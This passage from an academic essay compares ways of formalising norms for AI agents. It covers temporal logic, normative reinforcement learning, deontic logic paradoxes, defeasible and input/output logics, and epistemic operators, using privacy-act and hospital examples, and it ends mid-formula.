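The agent breaks the maintenance obligation if p is false at any point after the trigger and before the deadline, and breaks the achievement obligation if p stays false from the trigger until the deadline.

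Small differences between such formulas matter. An agent that acts exactly at the deadline is late under the achievement formula above, but on time under the definition by Alechina, Dastani and Logan in *Reasoning about Normative Update*. Their definition also contains a slip, because it requires the deadline to have arrived and also not to have arrived at any moment since the trigger, including the present one. As printed, it detects a missed deadline only if the triggering condition holds at that same moment. Their later version in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* corrects this by adding "at the previous moment". *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) warns that translating norms into LTL by hand invites human error, and the slip above shows that specialists make such errors too.

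### A privacy act in temporal logic

The best-known objection to writing norms in LTL comes from Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*. His example is a fictional privacy act based on Australian law:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
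3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

Let A mean that a company collects personal information, B that it destroys that information unread, C that a court order authorises the collection, and D that the company collects medical information, which the act treats as a separate category.

Suppose the company has no court order, collects both kinds of information at once, notices its mistake and destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses the collection of personal information but does not permit it. The company therefore never met the condition in section 3, so its collection of medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all of them agreed.

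Governatori calls the duty to destroy the data a compensatory obligation. A breach triggers it, and fulfilling it makes the situation lawful again, though less good than if the company had complied from the start. Only a breach can trigger it, because otherwise a company with a court order would have to destroy data the court had authorised it to collect. Compensatory obligations can also form a chain. In an example from *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, a customer must pay an invoice within 7 days, or failing that, with 5% interest within 15 days, or failing that, with 10% interest within a month.

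Since prohibitions are maintenance obligations, Governatori translates "A is forbidden" as G ¬A. Deontic logicians usually define permission as the absence of a prohibition, so "A is permitted" becomes ¬G ¬A, which is equivalent to F A. When there is a court order, the act would then imply both G ¬A and F A, which contradict each other. He therefore restricts the prohibition to cases without an order.

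The remedy needs more work. A formula that begins "if G ¬A and A, then" is useless, because G ¬A implies that A is false now and the condition can never be true. Governatori therefore defines a new operator, ⊗, for compensation. The formula ¬A ⊗ B is true if the company never collects personal information, or if it does so at some moment and B holds then or later. The operator is only an abbreviation, since LTL can already express this as G ¬A ∨ F(A ∧ F B). The act becomes four formulas:

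- N1: ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)
- N2: C → F A
- N3: G ¬A → G ¬D
- N4: F A → F D

In the company's run, C is false throughout, A and D are true at moment 1, and B is true at moment 2. N1 is true because the destruction follows the collection. N2 is true because there is no court order. N3 is true because the company collects personal information, which makes G ¬A false. N4 is true because the company collects both kinds of information. The run therefore satisfies all four formulas even though it breaks section 3.

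### Sorting runs instead of translating duties

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the translation is at fault. "The company may collect data" doesn't mean "the company will collect data", but N2 and N4 treat permission this way. Instead of translating each duty, they write a formula for each class of run. Slightly simplified, the formulas are:

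- Fully compliant: G(C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D))
- Weakly compliant: F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D)
- Violating: F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))

A run is fully compliant if the company collects nothing without an order. It is weakly compliant if the company collects personal information without an order at least once, B follows each time, and the company never collects medical information without an order. It is violating if, at some moment, the company has no order and either collects medical information or collects personal information without B ever following. Every run belongs to exactly one class. In Governatori's run, C is false and D is true at moment 1, so the violating formula is true and the other two are false, which matches the lawyers' verdict.

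Other runs show that N1–N4 also condemn lawful behaviour:

| Run | Verdict under the act | N1–N4 | The reply's formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order; A and D, then B | Illegal | All true | Violating |
| No order; A, then B; never D | Excused | N4 false | Weakly compliant |
| No order; A; never B or D | Illegal | N1 and N4 false | Violating |
| Order throughout; nobody collects anything | Lawful | N2 false | Fully compliant |

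The company in the second row destroys its illegal data and does not collect medical information. It fails N4, but would satisfy it if it also collected medical information illegally. Governatori mentions in a footnote that his formulas make F A and F D equivalent, and calls this harmless for his purposes. That seems to understate the problem. If collecting one kind of data requires a company to collect the other, the formulas represent the act poorly, and we can learn little about LTL from their failure.

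Governatori traces the paradox to how permission is defined. If "permitted" means "true in at least one lawful state", and the lawful states include those in which someone has compensated for a breach, then the breach itself counts as permitted. He says this makes the paradox easy to reproduce in standard deontic logic, and conjectures that it affects every logic that defines permission this way.

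The reply's formulas have a weakness too. They have no variables, so they cannot distinguish one file from another, and a company that collects two files and then destroys only the second counts as weakly compliant. Alechina and colleagues note that ¬read U destroyed would express the defence better than B, and that a real law would set a time limit.

### Who works out which duties are in force

Governatori had already conceded the central point, that his argument defeats one formalisation and does not show that LTL is unable to represent the act. Someone could list all the lawful runs and write formulas to fit them. He considers this useless because people would first have to work out which norms hold and when, and because checking a system against formulas derived from its own runs would always succeed.

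Alechina and colleagues take their formulas from the act, so a system can fail to satisfy them, and the complaint about checking does not apply. The complaint about human reasoning still does, because the formulas do not derive "collecting medical information is forbidden" from "collecting personal information is not permitted". Alechina and colleagues made that inference themselves when they wrote ¬C → ¬D.

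Governatori kept to his wider claim. *No Time for Compliance* (Governatori and Hashmi, 2015) makes the same argument about business processes. In the abstract of a later talk, on ACSW's page *Professor Guido Governatori*, he still maintains that temporal logic is unsuitable for modelling real norms.

Doing the normative reasoning by hand becomes a burden when the law changes. Suppose an amendment allows a company to collect personal information if the person consents (E). The act needs only one new clause. Section 3 refers to whatever permissions exist, so it then automatically permits collecting medical information too. But the three formulas mention C five times, and each mention has to become C ∨ E. An engineer could sensibly define a letter for "permitted to collect personal information" and change its definition once, but a person still has to get the definition right, which is difficult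 when permissions depend on each other or rules conflict.

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni's *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* separates two questions that were conflated in the dispute. The first is whether some LTL formula behaves like an obligation. The second is whether some LTL formula is true of exactly the runs that comply with an obligation.

They prove that no formula can behave like an obligation. Suppose a formula φ represented "p is obligatory when q" and was true of exactly the runs that comply. Its negation would represent "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every run complies with it and ¬φ would be true of every run. On any run that complies with the obligation, φ and ¬φ would then both be true, which is a contradiction.

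This proof places a strong requirement on φ, since negating the formula must also negate the norm. Alechina and colleagues did not need this requirement, because G(q → p) is enough to check compliance with a single obligation.

Neufeld and colleagues also automate turning a rulebook into a compliance formula. Their algorithm passes every combination of basic facts to a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, in which rules give way to exceptions and to higher-priority rules. If the prover derives a duty that the combination does not fulfil, the algorithm marks that combination as bad. The resulting LTL formula requires the agent never to enter a bad state. The algorithm must check 2^n combinations for n basic facts, but it runs only once, before training. A further step handles duties to act, though less reliably, because different actions can produce the same change of state. All the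 reasoning about exceptions and conflicts takes place in the deontic logic, and LTL is used only to express the result for the shielding tools.

### After a breach

A single compliance formula cannot adequately represent a duty that arises from a breach. If the hospital requires full compliance, any run that breaks the ban on sending fails, so deleting the duty to notify doesn't change which runs pass. If the hospital accepts weak compliance, the ban on sending becomes redundant, because an agent can leak any record as long as it notifies the patient. Neufeld and colleagues prove both results in general, with some conditions on how the norms interact. Weak compliance may be acceptable for late fees, but not for "do not kill, and if you kill, kill gently", a stock example from the literature on contrary-to-duty paradoxes.

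They illustrate the problem with a game in which a merchant carries goods through a forest. The merchant ought to avoid dangerous areas, but if it enters one, it ought to negotiate with bandits. Under the formula for full compliance, it cannot leave home because every way out crosses a dangerous area. Under the formula for weak compliance, its most profitable path leads through both dangerous areas. The merchant behaved as intended when a supervisor program queried the deontic prover during the game.

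One remedy is to let a norm refer to earlier breaches. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* does this by extending a branching-time logic, which represents several possible futures, with operators that record who broke which norm and when. For example, if someone drops litter in a plaza, the breach activates a second norm that requires them to pick it up within a few time steps, and breaking that norm leads to a fine.

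Another remedy is to keep a separate formula for each norm and weigh the breaches. If norms conflict, no plan can satisfy all of them, so the probability of full compliance is zero for every plan and can't be used to choose between them. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) instead lets a robot suspend a norm, with a penalty proportional to the norm's weight each time. The paper simulates a cleaning robot with weights of 1 for keeping rooms clean, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for preventing injuries to people.

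*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) also assigns each norm a number, used as the penalty for breaching it during training. Rewarding compliance works less well, because an agent counts as complying even when the norm is not in force, and may prolong its run to collect more rewards.

The 2026 study by Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler extends this method to neural networks that play Pac-Man. It repeats that no LTL formula faithfully models an obligation, and uses temporal formulas only to define breaches and exceptions. One of its rulebooks requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points, forbids eating any ghosts, and requires Pac-Man to stop for a turn after eating one. Agents trained with one learning method broke the ban 0.86 times per game on average, compared with 3.7 for agents trained without norms. They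 failed to eat a ghost in time in about 12% of games, and averaged 0.0 errors per game in stopping afterwards. This is good evidence that temporal formulas can guide an agent through conflicts and breaches once someone has chosen the penalties.

An inspector can tell from these formulas what counts as a breach, but not which norm the agent will break when two conflict. That depends on the penalties, which the researchers found by running 100 training trials for each rulebook and scoring the results against priorities they had set.

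## What does an obligation operator add, and which paradoxes come with it?

Neufeld and colleagues showed that no temporal formula behaves like an obligation, because negating an obligation should give a permission. An operator O for "it is obligatory that" can meet this requirement, because whether O p is true depends on what happens in other possible worlds, not on what the agent does in this one.

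### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic is the modal logic KD. It adds O to propositional logic, with two axioms and one rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists as follows:

- K: O(p → q) → (O p → O q)
- D: O p → ¬O¬p
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, so is O p

K lets duties combine, and D rules out having both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it. Necessitation makes every logical truth obligatory. This sounds odd, but logicians mostly accept it as a technical convenience. O¬p means "p is forbidden", and P p, defined as ¬O¬p, means "p is permitted".

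In the semantics, each world w has a set of ideal alternatives, and O p is true at w if p is true in all of them. The only requirement is that this set is never empty, which makes D valid: if O p and O¬p were both true at w, p would be both true and false in any ideal alternative. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, call the name "standard" a misnomer because specialists no longer treat the system as a standard, but they still measure other systems against it.

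The privacy act from the dispute about temporal logic shows what the operator adds. Governatori had translated "the company may collect personal information" as a statement that it will. In standard deontic logic, P a is true if the company collects personal information in at least one ideal world, even if it never does so in the actual one. The act's third section becomes ¬P a → O¬d: if the company may not collect personal information, it must not collect medical information. When there is no court order, O¬a holds, which is equivalent to ¬P a, so O¬d follows. Alechina and colleagues had to draw this conclusion by hand, but here it follows from the formulas, provided that a world with a breach does not count as ideal just because somebody has remedied the breach.

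Obligations can also be nested, as in O(O p → p), which means that duties ought to be fulfilled. This is not a theorem, because a world that is ideal by our standards might not be ideal by its own. Requiring every ideal world to be ideal by its own standards makes the formula valid, and K then gives O O p → O p. Whether a hospital wants the second formula depends on what the hospital means by the outer O. Patients who campaign for a new privacy rule believe that the agent ought to have a duty it does not yet have, so the second formula is wrong for them.

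Part of this power is available without a special obligation operator. Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger independently showed that one can define O p as □(¬p → v), where □ means "necessarily" and v means that someone has violated a norm. An added axiom says that violation is not inevitable. With a weak enough notion of necessity, the definition and the axiom yield exactly the theorems of standard deontic logic. The first-order rulebooks already have a Viol predicate that closely resembles v, but they lack the □.

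### Three derivations

In 1941 Alf Ross gave the example of a duty to mail a letter. Let m mean that someone mails it and b that someone burns it.

1. O m (premise)
2. m → (m ∨ b) (logical truth)
3. O(m → (m ∨ b)) (from 2, by necessitation)
4. O m → O(m ∨ b) (from 3, by K)
5. O(m ∨ b) (from 1 and 4)

A duty to mail the letter therefore implies a duty to mail it or burn it, which one can fulfil by burning it. Steps 2 to 4 work whenever one statement implies another, so whatever follows from something obligatory is itself obligatory. Logicians call this principle inheritance. Some philosophers see no paradox here, only a weak statement that nobody would bother to make when they could make the stronger one. That seems right for a program that looks for breaches, since burning the letter still violates the duty to mail it in line 1. But a program that gives an agent credit for each duty it fulfils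 would be misled, because burning the letter fulfils the duty in line 5 to mail it or burn it.

Roderick Chisholm's puzzle of 1963 is more serious. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. With g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them", the obvious translation gives:

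1. O g (premise)
2. O(g → t) (premise)
3. ¬g → O¬t (premise)
4. ¬g (premise)
5. O t (from 1 and 2, by K)
6. O¬t (from 3 and 4)
7. ¬O¬t (from 5, by D)

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other. The two conditionals have different forms, and giving them the same form removes the contradiction but makes one sentence redundant. If the third sentence becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from O g, because ¬g → ¬t is equivalent to g ∨ ¬t and the step from O g to O(g ∨ ¬t) is Ross's inference again. By the same reasoning, O g implies that it ought to be that if Jones doesn't go, he burns down their house. If the second sentence becomes g → O t, it follows from ¬g, because this kind of conditional is true whenever its condition is false.

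Deleting axiom D doesn't help much either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that Jones is then still obliged both to tell and not to tell, and that in any logic with K and necessitation, one such conflict makes everything obligatory.

James Forrester's 1984 paradox needs fewer premises. Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if he does, he ought to kill him gently. Let k mean that Smith kills Jones, and j that he kills him gently.

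1. O¬k (premise)
2. k → O j (premise)
3. k (premise)
4. O j (from 2 and 3)
5. j → k (killing gently is killing)
6. O k (from 4 and 5, by inheritance)
7. ¬O¬k (from 6, by D)

Smith is now obliged to kill Jones, and line 7 contradicts line 1. One reply is that the operator in line 2 is misplaced and the duty concerns only the manner of the act, so the line should read "it ought to be that if Smith kills Jones, he does so gently." That formula is consistent with the ban on killing but also follows from it, so it adds no new requirement.

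### The hospital's ban and its notice

Let s mean that the agent sends record 17 outside the care team, and n that it notifies the patient. The first rule is O¬s, the second is s → O n, and the log shows that s is true. The duty O n follows, as it should, and there is no contradiction. But O¬s and O n together imply O(¬s ∧ n), so in every ideal world the agent keeps the record within the care team and also notifies the patient of a leak that never happened. This result is known as the pragmatic oddity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with someone who ought to keep a promise and also apologise for breaking it.

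The contradiction appears once the hospital adds a sensible rule against sending notices about leaks that never happened, O(¬s → ¬n). Together with the ban, this rule implies O¬n, which contradicts O n (Chisholm's paradox). If n stands for a truthful notice, Forrester's paradox arises, because a truthful notice of a leak implies a leak, so O n implies O s. Rewriting the duty to notify as O(s → n) makes it follow from the ban, so deleting it would change nothing. The temporal formula for full compliance had the same defect.

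Adding time is a reasonable solution for this pair of rules. Before the agent sends the record, the ideal futures contain no leak. Afterwards, every possible future contains the leak, and the best of them also contain a notice. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, agree that explicit time makes such paradoxes disappear "in a way", but they point to versions in which nothing happens in sequence. For example, there ought to be no dog; if there is a dog, there ought to be a warning sign; if there is no dog, there ought to be no sign; and there is a dog. The hospital would face a similar problem if it told the agent to encrypt any record it sends outside the team, because the agent would then break the rule and limit the damage in the same act.

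### Ranking the worlds

Standard deontic logic divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal, so it cannot represent one breach as less bad than another. In 1969 Bengt Hansson proposed ranking the worlds instead. The resulting logics are called dyadic because their operator takes two arguments. O(q | p) means "given p, it ought to be that q", and it is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. An unconditional duty O q is O(q | ⊤), where ⊤ is any logical truth, so it is true if q holds in all the best worlds overall. Lennart Åqvist's system G gives axioms for a logic of this kind.

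The hospital's rules fit the following ranking:

| Rank | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 (best) | Sends nothing, gives no notice |
| 2 | Sends nothing, gives a notice |
| 3 | Sends the record, gives a notice |
| 4 (worst) | Sends the record, gives no notice |

This makes O(¬s | ⊤), O(¬n | ¬s) and O(n | s) true together, even in a world where the agent has sent the record, and none of the three follows from the others. More ranks can accommodate longer chains, such as a duty to tell the privacy officer if nobody tells the patient. The encryption rule causes no trouble either. From "given that the agent sends the record, it ought to encrypt it" we can infer only O(s | s), that given that it sends the record, it ought to send it. This formula is harmless if we read "given" as "taking as fixed", and System G has every formula of the form O(p | p) as an axiom. Ross's inference is still valid,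 however, because the best worlds in which someone mails the letter are also worlds in which someone mails or burns it.

The difficulty lies in getting from a conditional duty to an actual one. Two rules seem plausible:

- Factual detachment: from p and O(q | p), infer O q
- Deontic detachment: from O p and O(q | p), infer O q

After the leak, factual detachment gives O n, and deontic detachment applied to O¬s and O(¬n | ¬s) gives O¬n. A logic with both rules therefore reproduces Chisholm's contradiction. Hansson's semantics validates only deontic detachment, so an agent that has leaked a record and uses it to decide what to do now would conclude that it ought to give no notice, since in the best worlds there is nothing to report.

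A common compromise allows factual detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. Once an email has been sent, for example, the duty to notify becomes actual. The restriction matters in Forrester's case too, because the mere fact that Smith is going to kill Jones shouldn't oblige him to do it gently while he can still refrain. Similarly, an agent that plans to leak a record should be told not to send it before it is told to encrypt it. But if one represents a settled leak by discarding every world without it, O¬s is no longer true in the worlds that remain. Showing that the agent broke a rule therefore requires keeping the original ranking.

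José Carmo and Andrew Jones use two operators to keep both pieces of information. In their system, it is ideally obligatory that the agent neither sends the record nor gives a notice, and actually obligatory that it gives a notice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the system with meeting nine requirements they set, including recording the violation and avoiding the pragmatic oddity. The encyclopedia also objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action. The second objection seems less pressing for software, because the agent could act on the actual obligations while an auditor consults the ideal ones.

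Carmo and Jones revised their axioms several times between 1997 and 2022. The latest version still has a flaw, which Kjos-Hanssen (2026) demonstrates with an example about exam grades in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*.

1. Given a grade of A or B, it ought to be A. Given C or D, it ought to be C.
2. Given A or B, it therefore ought to be "A or C", because within that pair only A qualifies. Given C or D, it ought to be "A or C" for the same kind of reason.
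3. An obligation that holds in two contexts holds in their union, so given A, B, C or D, it ought to be "A or C".
4. An obligation persists in any narrower context where it can still be met, so given B, C or D, it ought to be "A or C".
5. Given B, C or D, it therefore ought to be C.

A student who cannot get an A ought to get a C, although a B is available and better. The axioms of the strongest 1997 version have a more serious problem. Kjos-Hanssen proves that every finite model of them has no obligations, only trivial ones, or a single forbidden world that everyone must avoid. All these results were checked in Lean, and logicians now use proof assistants on deontic logics in other ways too. Hansson's simpler semantics avoids the problem with grades because step 4 fails. The best of B, C and D is B, which is neither A nor C.

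### Norms as rules instead of truths

Every logic so far gives O p a truth value. Jørgensen's dilemma is that an order such as "John, leave the room!" is neither true nor false, yet orders seem to have logical consequences. The usual response is to distinguish the norm itself, which has no truth value, from the statement that John ought to leave according to the norms, which can be true.

Input/output logic, introduced by David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre in 2000, builds this distinction into its machinery. A norm is a pair (a, x), "if a, then x ought to be the case", and has no truth value. Given a set of norms G and a set of facts A, the simplest version computes the obligations as

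out(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A)))

where Cn adds all logical consequences. One takes the consequences of the facts, collects the second member of every norm whose condition is among them, and takes the consequences of the result.

For the hospital, G contains the ban (⊤, ¬s), the duty to notify (s, n), and (¬s, ¬n), and the log records s. The ban and the duty both apply, so the output contains ¬s, n and their conjunction, which is the pragmatic oddity. We can avoid it by finding the largest subsets of G whose output is consistent with the facts, and keeping only the output they all share. The only such subset drops the ban, because ¬s contradicts the log. Its output is n, so the agent must notify the patient. Pigozzi and van der Torre solve Chisholm's puzzle this way, and show that each norm in it makes a difference for some set of facts.

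This allows factual detachment without contradiction, but the ban disappears from the output once the agent has broken it. An auditor can recover the ban by running the same norms without the fact s.

The designer must also decide whether obligations can trigger further norms. They should in Makinson's example, where instructions to authors require 12-point type for a text area of 25 by 15 cm, and 10-point references with 12-point type. An author told to use that text area should conclude that the references must be in 10-point type. But if John owes Peter $1,000, and Peter must write a receipt once John pays, Peter has no duty to write one before then. The author controls every step, whereas Peter cannot assume that John will comply. In a hospital with several agents, the designer would need the same caution, and should not derive one agent's duties by assuming that another will comply.

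The drawback of input/output logic is that obligations exist only as outputs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear what a nested statement such as "it is permissible that it is obligatory that p" would mean in this logic, and far from obvious how to integrate the logic with logics of knowledge or agency. Input/output logic therefore loses much of what made the obligation operator attractive. It also keeps Ross's inference, because applying Cn to "notify the patient" also yields "notify the patient or publish the record".

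### Exceptions and explicit permissions

The third hospital rule allows the agent to send a record under a court order, c. In standard deontic logic, this rule becomes c → P s, where P s abbreviates ¬O¬s. Once a court issues an order, the theory contains both O¬s and ¬O¬s, so it is inconsistent. Writing the exception into the ban avoids this, but every new exception then requires another edit to the ban, as in first-order logic.

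Defeasible deontic logic, which Neufeld and colleagues used to work out their compliance formulas, leaves the ban as it is. A theory consists of facts, rules and a superiority relation that determines which rule prevails in a conflict. The hospital's version is short:

- r1: ⇒ O¬s
- r2: s ⇒ O n
- r3: c ⇒ P s
- r3 > r1

If the only fact is s, the theory yields O¬s and O n, and comparing these with the log shows a breach. If c is also a fact, r3 defeats r1, so the ban no longer follows and the agent has permission. The duty to notify still applies because nothing defeats r2. A hospital that doesn't want a notice in such cases can add a stronger rule that cancels this duty, without changing the other rules.

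The permission in r3 is explicit. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) distinguishes strong permission, where a norm explicitly permits the act, from weak permission, where no norm prohibits it. Standard deontic logic can define only weak permission. Some defeasible systems also use only weak permission. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023), for example, treats whatever a theory defeasibly proves as obligatory, and treats the failure to prove something as permission for its opposite. Weak permission is enough for acts that no rule mentions, but an auditor would want to distinguish a disclosure that a court authorised from one that nobody thought to forbid. According to Broersen and colleagues, input/output logic can define explicit permissions and exceptions too, although in 2013 these notions still lacked a proof theory.

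The main danger in defeasible logics is confusing an exception with a violation. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot illustrated this with regulations for holiday cottages. There must be no fence; if there is a fence, it must be white; if the cottage is near a cliff, there must be a fence. A white fence breaks no rule if it is near a cliff, but anywhere else it is still a violation, though a less serious one because the fence is white. If a logic automatically gives priority to the more specific rule, the rule about white fences cancels the ban on fences, just as the rule about cliffs does. Under the same policy, the encryption rule would make an encrypted leak lawful. Pigozzi and van der Torre call this loss of violated obligations the drowning problem, and add that the owner loses a reason to take the fence down. Stating priorities explicitly, as in r3 > r1, avoids this mistake, but somebody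 has to decide which rules are exceptions.

### Duties that conflict

Priorities don't help when neither duty outranks the other. The two rules that told the care robot both to call for help and not to call are an example, and axiom D makes such a pair inconsistent. Without D, a different problem arises:

1. O p and O¬p (the conflict)
2. O(p ∧ ¬p) (duties combine)
3. O r, for any r (by inheritance, since a contradiction implies everything)

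The robot would be obliged to set fire to the house. Neighbourhood semantics blocks both steps by replacing the set of ideal worlds with a list of obligatory propositions for each world. A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true, and O p is true at a world if p is on that world's list. The list can contain p and ¬p without containing their conjunction or anything that follows from either. Ross's and Forrester's derivations fail because they rely on inheritance, and Chisholm's fails because it relies on K.

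The weakest neighbourhood logic loses useful inferences. Suppose the robot also ought to check on the person, and ought to record the result if it does. It should follow that the robot ought to record the result, since the conflict over the phone call is unrelated, but in this logic it does not. One can restore selected principles by placing conditions on the lists, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with a similar example that giving up any one of the principles behind the explosion loses the inference. It describes a more recent remedy, adaptive logics, which suspend a principle only for the obligations that actually conflict.

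van der Torre and Tan keep both combination and inheritance but fix their order: one may combine duties first and weaken them afterwards, never the reverse. From O(f ∨ m) and O¬m, one can still combine the two into O(f ∧ ¬m) and then infer O f. From O p and O¬p, one can't reach an arbitrary O f, because that requires weakening p to f ∨ p before combining it with ¬p. Other restricted logics limit which formulas one may write in the first place.

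*Semantics for more plausible deontic logics* goes further, arguing that avoiding the paradoxes requires giving up the idea that "obligatory" means true throughout some set of worlds. It proposes starting instead from a preference relation and the principle that anything better than something permitted is itself permitted, but leaves open what kind of preference relation would work best.

### When possible worlds are too coarse

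Even the weakest neighbourhood logic gives logically equivalent statements the same deontic status, since they are true in the same worlds. Some philosophers think even this principle is too strong. For example, "the agent notifies the patient" is equivalent to "the agent notifies the patient and publishes the record, or notifies the patient and doesn't publish it", but the two seem different as instructions because the longer one appears to offer publication as an option.

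The difference affects permissions. If a hospital says the agent may send a document by post or by courier, people normally conclude that it may use either. This principle is known as free choice. Suppose a logic includes it, and let q mean that the agent publishes the record.

1. P n (premise)
2. P((n ∧ q) ∨ (n ∧ ¬q)) (from 1, by logical equivalence)
3. P(n ∧ q) (from 2, by free choice)

The argument turns permission to notify the patient into permission to notify the patient and publish the record. Someone who wants free choice must therefore reject the second step, which replaces a statement with a logically equivalent one. No semantics based on sets of worlds allows that rejection. It requires a hyperintensional operator, meaning one for which such a replacement can change the truth value of the whole sentence.

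Truthmaker semantics can give logically equivalent statements different contents. An exact truthmaker of "it is raining" is a state of rain and nothing more, while an exact truthmaker of "it is raining and sunny, or raining and not sunny" also includes whether it is sunny. Fine (2018) applies the idea to orders in *Compliance and Command I*, where an order's meaning is given by the actions that comply with it and the actions that contravene it. Burning the letter complies with "mail it or burn it" but not with "mail it", so the orders have different meanings. *Compliance and Command III* extends the account to orders of the form "if S, then do X", the form the hospital's duty to notify would require.

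*An Exact Truthmaker Semantics for Permission and Obligation* gives clauses for the two operators. Each act has one sphere of acts that it makes permissible and another of acts that it makes required. An act makes P φ true if every exact truthmaker of φ is in its sphere of permissibility, and makes O φ true if some exact truthmaker of φ is in its sphere of requirements. Permission to notify the patient therefore doesn't imply permission to either notify the patient or notify the patient and publish the record, because the second option includes publication, which is outside the sphere of permissibility. Free choice holds, meaning that permission to do one thing or another implies permission to do each, because every exact truthmaker of the "or" statement must be permissible. On the usual treatment of "or", a duty to mail the letter still implies a duty to mail it or burn it, but that duty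 no longer implies permission to burn it. The implied permission was probably the disturbing part of Ross's example.

As with reified duties, this fine grain means that authors must add many harmless inferences by hand. Elgin, in *Compliance and Conjunction*, grants that Fine's system resolves Ross's puzzle elegantly, but offers counterexamples to its semantics for orders joined by "and". Elgin argues that an action can comply with such an order without meeting Fine's conditions. These orders matter in a hospital, where even a simple rule may require the agent to notify the patient and log the notice.

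## Why are knowledge, belief and intention written as operators and not as predicates?

The hospital's fourth rule depends on what its agent believes, and its fifth on what outsiders know. A first-order rulebook can express knowing or believing with a predicate, but a predicate must apply to an object. If that object is a proposition built from people and things, the predicate gives wrong results when one person fits two descriptions. If it is a quoted sentence, a sentence that refers to itself can cause a contradiction. An operator avoids both problems because it applies to a formula instead of an object, though first-order logic can also avoid them in its own way.

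### The owner of the knife

Suppose an agent knows that the owner of a certain knife is the killer, but does not know that Moe is the killer. Moe in fact owns the knife. There is nothing contradictory about this, and many detective stories depend on it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, write the three facts with K as an ordinary first-order predicate and derive a contradiction:

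1. K(a, Killer(owner(knife))) (premise)
2. ¬K(a, Killer(Moe)) (premise)
3. Moe = owner(knife) (premise)
4. K(a, Killer(Moe)) (from 1 and 3)
5. Contradiction (from 2 and 4)

The mistake is in line 4. A first-order predicate applies to terms, which name things, so Killer(Moe) must be a term here, not a sentence. It names a proposition, much as notify(x) named a type of act when we treated duties as objects. This makes Killer a function, which always gives the same value for the same argument. Since Moe and the owner of the knife are the same person, Killer(Moe) and Killer(owner(knife)) name the same proposition, and whatever is true of it under one name is true under the other.

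Moore (1980), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, discusses an older example from John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, a function that gives a person's idea of a thing. If two safes happen to have the same combination, the function has to give the same idea for both combinations, even if the person knows the combination of only one safe. McCarthy and Hayes therefore used a separate function for each kind of thing, and admitted that this was clumsy.

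The same error would distort the hospital's rule about impostors. Suppose the agent believes that the owner of a certain email account is an impostor, and the account belongs to Dr Hale, whom the agent trusts. A belief predicate of this kind would imply that the agent believes Dr Hale is an impostor, and therefore that the agent breaks the rule whenever it sends Dr Hale a record.

### Quoted sentences

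Applying the predicate to quoted sentences blocks line 4. "Moe is the killer" and "the owner of the knife is the killer" are different strings of letters, whoever owns the knife. However, Richard Montague proved in 1963 that such a predicate makes a theory inconsistent under three assumptions, which Petzolt (2008) lists in *A Paradox Remains*. With K"s" for "the sentence s is known", they are:

- The theory contains Robinson's arithmetic, a weak theory of addition and multiplication.
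- K"s" → s, for every sentence s.
- If s is a theorem, so is K"s".

The second assumption means that whatever is known is true, and the third that every theorem is known. The arithmetic is there because one can code sentences as numbers. A theory that can add and multiply can then construct a sentence d that is equivalent to "d is not known", and the contradiction takes five lines:

1. d ↔ ¬K"d" (by construction)
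2. K"d" → d (what is known is true)
3. ¬K"d" (from 1 and 2, since if d were known it would be true, and so not known)
4. d (from 1 and 3)
5. K"d" (from 4, because d is now a theorem)

Beliefs can be false, so the second assumption does not apply to them. But Richmond Thomason proved a similar result for belief in 1980. He showed that, under some plausible conditions, an ideal reasoner whose beliefs are consistent and include everything that follows from them cannot believe that Robinson arithmetic is true.

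Montague's argument doesn't apply to an operator, because an operator attaches to a formula and not to the name of one, so d can't be constructed. Even with a predicate, a hospital may be able to avoid the contradiction. Calculating deadlines requires addition but not multiplication, and a theory that has only addition can't code its own sentences in the way the argument requires. A theory with full arithmetic can stay consistent by limiting the second and third assumptions to sentences that do not contain K, but it then loses these principles for knowledge about knowledge, such as what one agent knows about what another knows.

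### Knowledge as a quantifier over worlds

Moore found a way to express knowledge in first-order logic without either problem. His motive was practical: in 1980 there were no known techniques for efficient automatic deduction directly in modal logics, the logics of operators such as K and O. He therefore wrote the possible-worlds semantics of the knowledge operator as first-order axioms. Let R(a, w, w′) mean that world w′ is compatible with everything agent a knows in world w. Then a knows φ in w if and only if

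∀w′ (R(a, w, w′) → φ is true in w′)

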